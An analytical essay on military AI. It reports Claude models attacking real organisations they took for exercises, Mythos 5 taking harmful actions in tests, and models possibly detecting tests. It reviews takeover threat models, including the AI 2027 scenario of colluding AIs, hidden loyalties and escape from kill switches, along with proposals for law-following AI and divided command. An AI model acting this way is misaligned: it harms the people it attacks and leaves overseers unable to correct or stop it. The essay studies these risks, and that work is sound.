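Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But armed forces do conduct cyberattacks, and their agreement with Anthropic already allowed them to use Claude for this. Armies also hold exercises that imitate war as closely as possible, so a military AI would often have some reason to think that its target was not real, and a reckless one might believe this too easily.

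Newer models do better. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But most officers who behaved this way 30 percent of the time would lose their careers, and Anthropic's checks before release had not detected that Mythos 5 had a problem this serious.

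### Safe because weak

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The company's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

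METR described this review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited limited capabilities a year earlier, when the models were considerably weaker.

METR's reviewers are mostly relying on the last of the four premises being false. They think today's models could not win, but are much less sure that the models' aims are right. This is a reasonable basis for using such models now, but a poor one for planning an army around their successors, because every company involved is working hard to make its models more capable.

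### If training succeeds

Many people expect training to keep producing obedient systems. Companies find it hard to sell a product that ignores its customers' instructions, and armies are unusually demanding customers. Bengio doubts that commercial pressure is enough, since companies have often sold dangerous products when the harm fell on someone else. But an AI that ignored orders would harm the buyer directly, so commercial pressure may work better here than it did with fossil fuels. The falling rates of blackmail and biased reasoning in AI systems also give some support to the view that training will keep them obedient.

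Bengio points out that even if people knew how to control superintelligence, they would still lack the political institutions to stop someone from abusing it, and anyone plotting to take power would then have machines that reliably obeyed.

A made-up example shows how the balance changes. Say that if advanced AI obeys, there is a 10 percent chance that someone uses it to seize power, and that if it does not obey, there is a 50 percent chance that it takes control itself:

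| Chance that AI obeys | Risk of human takeover | Risk of AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 2.5% | 12% |

Better alignment cuts the total risk by more than half, so it is well worth having. But human misuse then makes up about four-fifths of the remaining risk, up from a sixth. The improvement could also disappear if more people tried to misuse AI because it was reliable. If the chance of misuse rose from 10 to 30 percent, the total risk in the second row would be 31 percent, slightly higher than before alignment improved.

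The answer depends largely on what "obey" means. An AI that followed every order from whoever held the password would be very useful to someone plotting a coup. One that followed only lawful orders would be less useful, but commanders might see its refusals as a malfunction, as the judges in the Anthropic case feared. Developers can make progress on misalignment without choosing between these two kinds of obedience. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" did not settle who decides what is lawful.

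### What today's models can show about stronger ones

The behaviour of existing models can show what is possible. In 2026, models that their makers had tested carefully attacked real organisations without anyone intending it. Before then, a sceptic could reasonably say that AI systems misbehaved only in artificial stories about affairs and imaginary companies. The attacks also show that developers can misjudge the cause of such behaviour, as Anthropic did in July.

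Good behavior by present models is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. If an AI obeyed in all of 1,000 independent tests, the results would show with 95 percent confidence only that it disobeys less than about 0.3 percent of the time. An army that gave it 10,000 orders a day might still see up to 30 disobeyed. Even that estimate applies only to situations like the tests. Mythos 5 behaved badly in a fifth of the British runs, while Anthropic found only four serious incidents in 481 million records, but most of those records involved nothing like a cyberattack.

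More testing would not solve this problem if the AI could tell when someone was testing it. Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that models can detect tests and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Evidence that newer models behave better is encouraging, but all the models compared had little chance of defeating their developers.

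The most informative experiment would give a very capable AI a real opportunity to take control and see whether it declined, but nobody could run that experiment safely. Armies have a similar problem with ambitious generals, and they manage it by promoting officers slowly and making sure that other generals could arrest them. The same approach could work with AI while something else remains strong enough to stop it.

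## What could destroy, absorb or end human armed forces?

At present, armed forces are strong enough to stop a misbehaving AI, because soldiers can seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. They could lose that strength in at least five ways. A hostile AI might defeat them. They might give AI so much of their own work that it ended up running them. Competition might push them to gradually replace their people with machines, without anyone deciding to have an army of machines. A foreign state with a large lead in AI might force them to disarm. A single world authority might leave them with nobody to fight.

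Most of the ways human armed forces could be destroyed, absorbed or ended would involve no battle. In some cases, the uniforms, ranks and bases would remain long after people had stopped commanding anything important.

### Defeat by a hostile AI

To defeat the world's armies, an AI would have to hide its intentions, spread to enough computers that nobody could switch it off, get control of weapons or factories, and keep itself running once the fighting began. In their 2018 book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger list the AI's enemies as its own creators, nation states, other teams building AI and any existing rival AIs. They think stopping the other teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because a second AI might be much harder to fight than an army.

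They also point out that an AI making an early bid for power might not be superintelligent yet. It would be short of time and prone to mistakes, and would probably choose simple, brutal plans because these take less computing. An AI with much better technology might be able to dominate the world without killing anyone. So a weaker AI could be more dangerous to soldiers than a stronger one, provided it was strong enough to start a war.

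An advanced AI could disable an army without destroying its tanks one by one, by attacking the software that armies use to order fuel, pay soldiers and pass on commands. The AI model Claude Mythos found flaws in every major operating system.

AI also depends on supply lines, and they are more fragile than an army's. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, its chips come from a handful of complex factories, and people maintain all of it. Infantry can fight for a while with rifles, diesel and paper maps. A war that brought down the power grid would be terrible for civilians, but it might well disable the AI before the infantry. This is the best reason to doubt that an AI could defeat armies soon, and it will remain a good reason until robots can run power stations and chip factories by themselves.

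Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could kill everyone. He describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded in 2025 that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, though not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident. Even launching every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors.

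They found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win people's help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people.

A finding that human extinction would be very hard to cause does not show that armed forces would be very hard to defeat. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could hardly field an army. An AI could also defeat armed forces while killing far fewer people.

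The study also covers only dangers that its three researchers could analyse, and a superintelligence might think of something they did not. A reader commenting on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an online reply, made this point jokingly. The reader suggested asking sceptics how many people an AI could kill at most, and then asking whether that was really the best plan they could think of. However, the same argument would make any danger seem possible, so it is a reason for modesty about the study rather than evidence against it.

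In a second paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do at short notice if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of good countermeasures makes it extremely important to prevent the situation from arising. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those are the measures soldiers would be best at, and they would work only if somebody ordered them before the AI had spread.

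To give that order in time, commanders would have to know what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible. An army that wrongly blamed a foreign government might go to war with it, which would help the AI.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that companies were already building their own ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

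### Absorption into military AI

An AI might gain power by working for an army instead of fighting one. Turchin and Denkenberger think rebellion is harder, because the AI would have to escape human control and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict, since escaping favours a small, agile program focused on the outside world, while self-improvement takes a large program that spends a long time working on itself. A rebellious AI would also have to fight its creators, and nobody would restart it if it crashed halfway.

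An AI whose owners helped it would avoid these problems, so it would probably improve faster than one that rebelled against them. Armed forces have more reason to give an AI power over the outside world than people who want it to solve exotic maths problems. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect the winning project to be military, or at least to have military aims. The AI could still turn on its owners after they had taken over the world together.

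Armies already use AI in drones, and the chapter predicts that they will also hand over strategic planning, logistics, targeting, communications and even dealings with politicians. This would not require AI that improves itself or wants anything. AI could also fail disastrously in any of these roles. An automated warning system could report an attack that wasn't happening, and a planning system could advise commanders to strike first or lose forever. Two military AIs could go from a stable standoff to war in minutes, or even milliseconds, much as automated trading contributed to the sudden stock market crash of 2010.

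Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of this idea in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*. One of its characters predicts that the United States and the Soviet Union will build computers to run their military strategy, and that each computer will first ask its government to make it bigger. The character expects parliaments to eventually lose their say, because the other side may take the lead while they debate the money.

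Lem's computers do not have to rebel, because delay becomes such a disadvantage that no one can object. The plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command faintly resembles this, since its organisers were prepared to go ahead without new legislation, although in that case the hurry came from officials.

Commanders could lose control over decisions in the same way. Ben Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes this change by extending a common set of military terms. A human "in the loop" approves each important action, while one "on the loop" watches and can interrupt. Zweibelson adds a human "behind the loop", who can't keep up with the system, and finally one "under the loop", when the AI governs the whole society.

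An army whose AI systems acted before its officers could review their decisions would still have a headquarters, but the staff would spend their time finding out what the army had just done.

The main weakness of Turchin and Denkenberger's argument is that companies, rather than armed forces, have led the development of AI. The chapter allowed for this, suggesting that governments might seize civilian research as they did at the start of the Manhattan Project. But if a company keeps the most capable AI, an AI seeking power might do better to help that company.

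We also cannot tell from the argument whether a particular AI is waiting to turn on its owners. If the AI is obedient, absorption gives its commanders an army that does whatever they want.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, the leading American AI company finds signs in October 2027 that its best model is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story splits in two depending on what it decides.

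In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", the developers keep using the model because China is close behind. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people, and the successor gradually wins the trust of the government and the military. Both countries fear war, so they build enormous numbers of robots and AI-run weapons, which will replace their armies. The American and Chinese AI systems then make a secret bargain, which they present to their governments as a peace treaty. An AI that they design together replaces them both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. The two armies never fight each other or the AI.

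In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using the suspect model and has researchers build a safer one whose reasoning people can read, which eventually leads to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI is still misaligned, and it betrays its government in a deal with the American AI. Around 2030 the Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup assisted by drones, followed by a world government that is named for the United Nations but controlled by the United States. People survive and most become rich, but the few who direct the superintelligence have more power than any government has ever had.

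To soldiers, the two endings would look much the same until 2030. In both, machines come to make up most of the fighting strength of two great powers, and a treaty ends the arms race. A colonel could not tell from his orders whether the committee controlled the AI or the AI controlled the committee.

AI 2027 does not claim to know the date. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published it, but their median estimates were later. Building robots on that scale within a few years is probably the least convincing part of both endings, since even a superintelligence would have to wait for the factories. A slower build-up would give people more time to notice that something was wrong, but it would not necessarily change who the machines obeyed in the end.

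### Gradual replacement

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a plot or a hostile AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Governments need workers to tax, clerks to administer the law, and soldiers and police to enforce it. As AI takes over this work, governments have less need to keep those people satisfied. Citizens might keep the right to vote and protest, but a government that had automated its security forces and lived off taxes on AI companies would lose little by ignoring them.

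Money adds to the military pressure to automate, since machines draw no pensions.

An army of 500,000 people that replaced a tenth of its remaining personnel with machines every year would have about 174,000 people after ten years, 61,000 after twenty and 21,000 after thirty. Each year's cut would look like an ordinary budget saving, and nobody would ever vote to abolish the human army. At some point the remaining people would be too few to stop the machines, and the army could easily pass that point without anyone noticing.

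Headcount alone doesn't prove much. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.3 million today, and civilians still control them. Whether the remaining people do essential work matters more. An army with 21,000 mechanics whom no machine could replace might be easier to stop than one with 174,000 people in ceremonial jobs.

Critics of the paper object that if AI systems do what people ask, people can ask them for help in staying in control. A defence minister could ask an AI adviser to predict where automation was leading, and voters could use their own AI advisers to check the minister's claims. One reply is that every country might see the danger and still be unable to stop automating alone. If one country kept its human crews while its enemy replaced them, it would be losing militarily, and good advice would not change that.

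The argument for gradual disempowerment seems stronger for economies than for armies. No one is in charge of a market, so it can drift away from what people want and no one can order it back. An army has a commander by law, and if its machines are obedient, gradually replacing soldiers with them gives that commander more power. In that case, rule by a few people is more likely than gradual disempowerment.

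Human command of armed forces depends on commanders still understanding what they are choosing. A president might pick one of three war plans that an AI had written using information it selected. The president could reject all three, but would have to ask the same AI for a fourth.

### Disarmament by a leading state

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could dissolve the armed forces of every rival, as the Allies dissolved those of Germany and Japan in 1945. Both countries had new forces within about ten years, encouraged by the United States, which wanted help against the Soviet Union. A state that dominated the whole world would have no such reason to let anyone rearm.

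To do this, it would need to keep a lead in AI long enough to turn that lead into weapons, make its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and demand that those rivals disarm under inspection.

The first requirement depends partly on how many other teams are close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that would each succeed at a random moment in the same year, which would put about eight hours between the first two. They accept that most AI teams are not trying to build general AI, so the real number is much smaller. With five serious teams, the average gap would be two months.

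It is unclear whether a two-month lead would be enough. Bostrom expects the leader's advantage to grow, because each improvement makes the next one easier. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress may slow as AI becomes more intelligent, allowing the second team to catch up. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) gives the example of the United States reaching AGI in early 2028 with China three to six months behind, and thinks this lead might be too short. The lead of one or two years that Aschenbrenner describes would be more useful.

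A monopoly does not always lead to domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not disarm the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its public had just been through a world war. A state with superintelligence might be more tempted to dominate others because it could do so with less effort and bloodshed.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

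Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that one state could disarm the rest. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. A weaker state can deter an attack if it is able to destroy a few of the attacker's cities, even if it could not win a nuclear war.

AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down missiles or break into the systems that pass on launch orders. But it would have to do this almost perfectly. The table shows what would happen if a rival had 400 warheads and the attacker had the same independent chance of stopping each one, either before launch or in flight:

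| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance of stopping all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

A defence that stopped 99 percent of warheads would be extremely hard to build, and an attacker relying on it would probably still lose four cities. The attacker would also have to trust the 99 percent figure without ever having tested the defence in a real nuclear war.

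The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the outcomes are independent. If an AI secretly took over the rival's launch system, it might stop every warhead at once. The attacker's chance of complete success would then be roughly the chance that the takeover worked. Submarines whose crews can launch without further messages from home would be much harder to disable this way, so a state worried about AI has a reason to keep people and simple equipment in its nuclear forces.

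Rivals might also attack first. Zweibelson warns that a country about to reach AGI may be vulnerable only for the short time before it can use the technology, and that some governments might see this as a reason to launch a nuclear first strike. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger similarly thought that countries falling behind in AI, such as Russia, might attack research sites, chip factories or scientists because they expected to lose everything later. An attempt to disarm the world without bloodshed could therefore start a nuclear war before the AI was ready to prevent one.

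### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals have a less drastic option, which is to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, attack power stations or the data centres themselves. Because every state would expect this, none would make such a bid. The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

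An example with invented numbers shows why sabotage might come first. Suppose that domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and that covertly sabotaging the rival would do the state 5 units of harm and work half the time. Sabotage is worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the rival will dominate it. If the sabotage fails, an open military strike might do the state 60 units of harm and work four times in five, which makes it worthwhile only if the chance of domination is above 75 percent. The state might therefore sabotage its rival often but rarely go to war with it.

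But it would have to estimate those chances correctly. Progress towards superintelligence happens inside a computer and may speed up suddenly, so it is harder to detect than a nuclear strike. A government could mistake an ordinary new model for a bid for dominance, or wait until sabotage no longer worked.

Several RAND researchers questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to attack first to prevent something from happening. A state could also spread its computing over many sites, bury it or keep backup copies of its models, so sabotage might only cause a delay. Supporters can answer that large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, and that even a delay might give governments time to negotiate.

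That answer is fairly persuasive for now, because training the best models still takes enormous installations. It will become less persuasive if better algorithms let a state train equivalent models with far fewer chips.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win or slow the AI race. It would do this partly by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter its adversaries' new weapons. Armed forces would still have plenty to do under this strategy, but most would have no role left if a bid for dominance succeeded.

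### Disbandment under a single authority

Armies could also end because nobody needed them. Bostrom's singleton, a single authority over the whole world, would be able to "solve all major global coordination problems". If those problems included every dispute between countries, governments could disband their armies or let them gradually shrink away.

In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2023) argues that no human group has ever created a lasting singleton because people are not intelligent enough to run the whole of civilisation well. A superintelligent AI might be, and then war as we understand it "could end". War could also end because the AI exterminated people, or because people wrecked the planet trying to stop it. The AI might let governments believe that they still controlled their own security when the keys they held were fake.

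In 2023 Zweibelson thought all this was a long way off. He cited Bostrom's estimate of a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2100, and told readers there was no need for alarm yet. In February 2026, he wrote that AI exceeding human abilities should arrive within "the next decade or less".

His idea of how armies would end had also changed. The 2026 article describes a "phantasmal war", in which an AI attacks people's shared sense of what is real. It might flood the media with convincing fakes, crash the markets and paralyse government offices without firing a shot. Armies would not lose on the battlefield, because "no soldier will leave the barracks". In one fictional scene, set in June 2030, 80 percent of Taiwan's people suddenly stop wanting to resist China. Most of those who still want to resist hardly use computers or social media.

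An AI that could fake every broadcast, message and phone call would take the coordination problem from Singh's work on coups to an extreme. It might leave a whole army unsure what other soldiers would do. But soldiers live together and can talk face to face, which would make them harder to isolate than people who know each other only online.

The more extreme versions of Zweibelson's theory are also hard to test. If people could lose a war without ever noticing, peace would be consistent with both victory and defeat. The theory is more useful where it can be checked, for example on whether a propaganda campaign can change the minds of most of a population within days, though nothing so far suggests that one can.

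A singleton might keep armies even if it did not need them to control its own subjects. Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI that had armed itself to take over the world might never disarm, because it could always imagine another enemy, such as a mutinous copy of itself or an alien civilisation. They compare it to the Soviet Union, which promised workers a better life and then spent a huge share of its resources on weapons. Zweibelson also expects an AI expanding into space to want some means of defence, although people might have no part in it.

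Still, some countries have given up their armies voluntarily. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, after a civil war, and has since relied on police, treaties and the goodwill of stronger countries. This removed the main means of staging a military coup, but also a defence against invasion. Costa Rica could give up its army partly because other countries kept theirs. If every country did the same, they would all depend on the singleton, and nobody could make it keep its promises.

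### What would remain of the army

The five routes lead to different institutions, and sometimes the same route can end in more than one way:

| Route | What happens to the armed force | Who is in command afterwards | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat by a hostile AI | Destroyed or powerless | The AI | AI still depends on people for power, chips and repairs |
| Absorption | Keeps its name and budget | A few people if the AI obeys, otherwise the AI | Companies, not armies, have the best AI |
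| Gradual replacement | Keeps its name but loses most of its people | A few people, or nobody who understands the decisions | Commanders can still change course if the machines obey |
| Disarmament by a leading state | The losers' forces end and the winner's survives | The winner's leaders, if they control their AI | Nuclear retaliation and sabotage |
| Disbandment | Ends, or becomes a police force | Whoever controls the singleton, or the singleton itself | Nobody has ever created a world authority |

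Absorption and gradual replacement require the fewest new inventions, at least in their early stages. Armies already use AI to find targets, and some strategists want smaller staffs. Each of the other routes depends on something that does not exist yet, such as robots that can maintain a power grid, a nearly perfect defence against nuclear missiles or an authority that every country obeys.

One route can also lead to another. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a hostile AI wins easily because the armies have already integrated it. A state that wanted to disarm its rivals would probably automate its own forces first, and its leaders might then find they had lost control of them. A general who watched only for an attack by an outside AI would miss the danger from the AI already running his supply depots.

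Defeat or disarmament would be obvious, but with absorption or gradual replacement, officers could keep signing orders for years without knowing whether their approval still affected what the force did. One test would be to switch the AI off for a week during an exercise and see what the force could still do. If an army would not risk this because an enemy might attack during the test, it would already depend on the AI too much to switch it off in a crisis.

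## What could stop armed AI from serving a few people?

If an army depends too much on its AI to switch it off, it needs another way to stop the AI from carrying out a terrible order. The AI could refuse, as soldiers sometimes do. If it obeys every order, nobody takes over the soldier's role of refusing, but an AI that judges orders first could override a valid command because of bad judgement or bad aims.

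One compromise is to let an AI refuse orders but forbid it to act against the people who give them. A robot that wrongly refuses an order usually does less damage than one that wrongly arrests the president. But a refusal could still lose a battle, and a plotter who controlled a few machines would benefit if all the others did nothing.

Robots running copies of one model would probably all react to an order the same way, whereas soldiers might react in many different ways. In Beijing, General Xu's refusal achieved little because no other commander joined him. If a model refused an order, the whole force could refuse at once. That would be good if the order was to shoot protesters, but disastrous if the order was to repel an invasion and the model had misunderstood the situation.

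### One order, three designs

Imagine that large crowds have surrounded government buildings in an American city. Hardly anyone is armed. The president declares an insurrection and orders 2,000 armed robots to clear the streets. The governor says the police can cope, and a federal judge orders the president to stop. The president's lawyers reply that the judge has no power to interfere.

Robots designed to obey the commander-in-chief would clear the streets, and the judge's order would matter only if the president chose to respect it. This design works well when the president is in the right. In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas was obstructing a court order to admit nine black students to a school in Little Rock, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers so that the students could attend. Robots that held back whenever a governor objected would have helped the governor keep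 them out.

Robots designed to obey the law as they read it might also enter the city, because even a careful reading could find the deployment lawful. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home in loosely defined emergencies, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president decides whether such an emergency exists. The robots would have a much better case for refusing to shoot unarmed people, because the Constitution limits the force that officials may use. Their refusal would prevent a massacre, but their presence on the streets might be enough for a president who wanted to frighten the opposition.

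Commanders could also get around such a refusal by falsely reporting gunmen in the crowd, since a robot two streets away might be unable to check the report.

The remaining design makes the robots wait until several officials or a court have approved the order. As an example with made-up numbers, take five officials who each decide independently. Each has a 30 percent chance of approving an illegal order and a 95 percent chance of approving a valid one:

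| Who must approve | Chance that an illegal order passes | Chance that a valid order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 95% |
| Any three of the five | 16% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.2% | 77% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials is better in both respects than relying on one, while requiring all five would block almost a quarter of valid orders. However, if the president could appoint three officials who would approve anything, the three-of-five rule would never stop him.

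A president can get around officials who refuse an order by finding one who will carry it out. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order the same evening.

A legislature is harder to replace, and it can act quickly. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. They had time partly because the soldiers were slow and reluctant. Robots might have emptied the building before the vote, so with a robot army, the legislature's approval would have to come before any deployment.

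### AI that follows the law

The legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the law-reading design in *Law-Following AI*. They consider AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and argue that such agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and think a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

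*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, assumes that those people have their own duty to obey the law. This duty stops an employer from profiting by having someone else do the illegal work. Software has no such duty today, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, somewhat as it came to treat corporations as legal persons.

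Another option is to punish officials who misuse AI. But legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of punishment is weakest in government, where abuse could do the most harm. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want officials to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving the agents government power.

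Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which would be hopeless for a phrase like "unreasonable search". Today's models can read statutes and court rulings directly. They could also look up recent changes to the law and ask a lawyer about hard cases.

Even with a perfect legal library, an AI would have trouble with a dispute that courts were still deciding. In June 2025, President Trump took control of California's National Guard and sent troops to Los Angeles over the governor's objections. On 12 June a federal judge ruled that he had acted illegally, and within hours an appeals court suspended the ruling. A robot that followed the latest valid court order would at least have had an answer. But it would need a secure way to receive such orders, because anyone who could forge one could stop the army, and it would need a way to determine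 which court outranked which.

*AI-enabled coups* considers several ways for an AI to handle unclear rules and finds a danger in each. The AI could try to do what the rule's author meant, but this would give the author too much power, especially if nobody else knew the intended meaning. It could defer to a committee or a supreme court, but that body could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that baselessly claimed the powers of president and parliament, but an AI trained to defer completely would obey it. If the AI relied on its own reading, someone might find a loophole that it considered reasonable. The paper recommends putting enormous effort into testing strange cases in advance, which seems right, but testing cannot cover all of them.

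Some dangerous acts, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, might not break any existing law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. Criminal law also relies heavily on intent, and nobody has settled what it would mean for an AI to intend something.

A ruler could also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's approval. The Nazis had already arrested or driven away many of the deputies who would have voted against the act. An AI that obeyed any law published in the official gazette would have served Hitler from then on. One that examined how the act had passed might have refused, but few governments would want to leave that political judgement to a machine.

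Law-following AI could still be useful despite these problems. A system that refused only clearly illegal orders would stop a president from having opposition legislators shot, which is far better than a system that refused nothing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously describe law-following AI as "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

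### What companies tell their models

AI companies have begun to write their own rules about illegitimate power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have, and the company uses it in training. It compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and tells Claude not to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, finds the constitution's treatment of conscientious objection particularly striking.

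To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to bodies such as courts, and is acting openly. The president in the example won an election and gave the order publicly, but he is ignoring a judge, and Claude would have to decide how much that matters. Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement for most such questions, but it absolutely forbids a few things, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society.

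OpenAI puts more weight on rules and human instructions. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives some instructions more authority than others. OpenAI (2025) included "red-line principles" against persecution, mass surveillance and "eroding participation in civic processes", but coups are not on the list. When two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

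*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. The new version warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". It also tells models to support human oversight and shutdown, and to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when they appear to be in a simulation. That last rule would be valuable in an army, because Claude models have attacked real organisations they mistook for part of an exercise.

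Claude has more freedom than OpenAI's models to recognise a new kind of power grab, but that freedom could also lead it to see one where there is none. OpenAI's models should be more predictable, but an instruction to support human oversight is of limited help when a president and a judge both claim the right to oversee them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that its published rules would govern a robot soldier. OpenAI wrote that its red lines apply "across all deployments" of its models, but its contract with the Pentagon forbids only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Time magazine that the company would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same constitution. So the constitution's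 comparison of Claude to a soldier might not apply to the version the military uses.

It is also unclear what Claude should do if the people controlling it have no right to. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* points out that Claude is normally allowed only to object when it disagrees with Anthropic, but that these limits no longer apply if it has good reason to think it has been stolen, for example by the Wagner mercenary group. After a coup, each side might tell Claude that the other had stolen it.

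The companies can also change these rules, and a chief executive planning to misuse the model might start by doing so. A writer for Lawfare objects to calling Anthropic's rules a "constitution", because a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic does not explain who must approve changes.

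### Dividing command over machines

Rules could instead limit how many machines one person commands. *AI-enabled coups* suggests two ways to do this. An army could keep its normal hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command the whole force only through officers who might refuse. Or a large group of weapons could act together, but only after several people approved its orders. Bigger changes of plan would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

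Keeping the junior officers would preserve much of the old check, but it would give up some of the savings and speed that made automation attractive. If 10,000 machines had one officer for every 50, the army would still need 200 officers at the lowest level. That seems a small burden for a rich country, but it would be harder to justify keeping those officers if a rival army appeared to manage without them.

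The report also raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a rebellion. The president in the example could then send robots to guard a building but would need people to clear the crowd. This rule is simple, but a machine may not reliably distinguish citizens from invaders, and a determined president could call the protesters foreign agents.

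Another suggestion is a remote off-switch, wired in so that it does not depend on the AI's training. This could stop a force that was secretly loyal to a few people, but whoever held the switch could disarm the country, and an enemy would try very hard to steal it. Dividing control of the switch among several people would reduce that danger.

### Suppliers, auditors and lawmakers

Buying robots from several companies protects an army against a hidden loyalty in one company's AI only if the models that run the robots also come from independent suppliers. Using several suppliers complicates training and repairs, and may leave the army with weaker machines if one supplier is far ahead. A defence secretary could remove this protection by excluding suppliers who refuse his terms.

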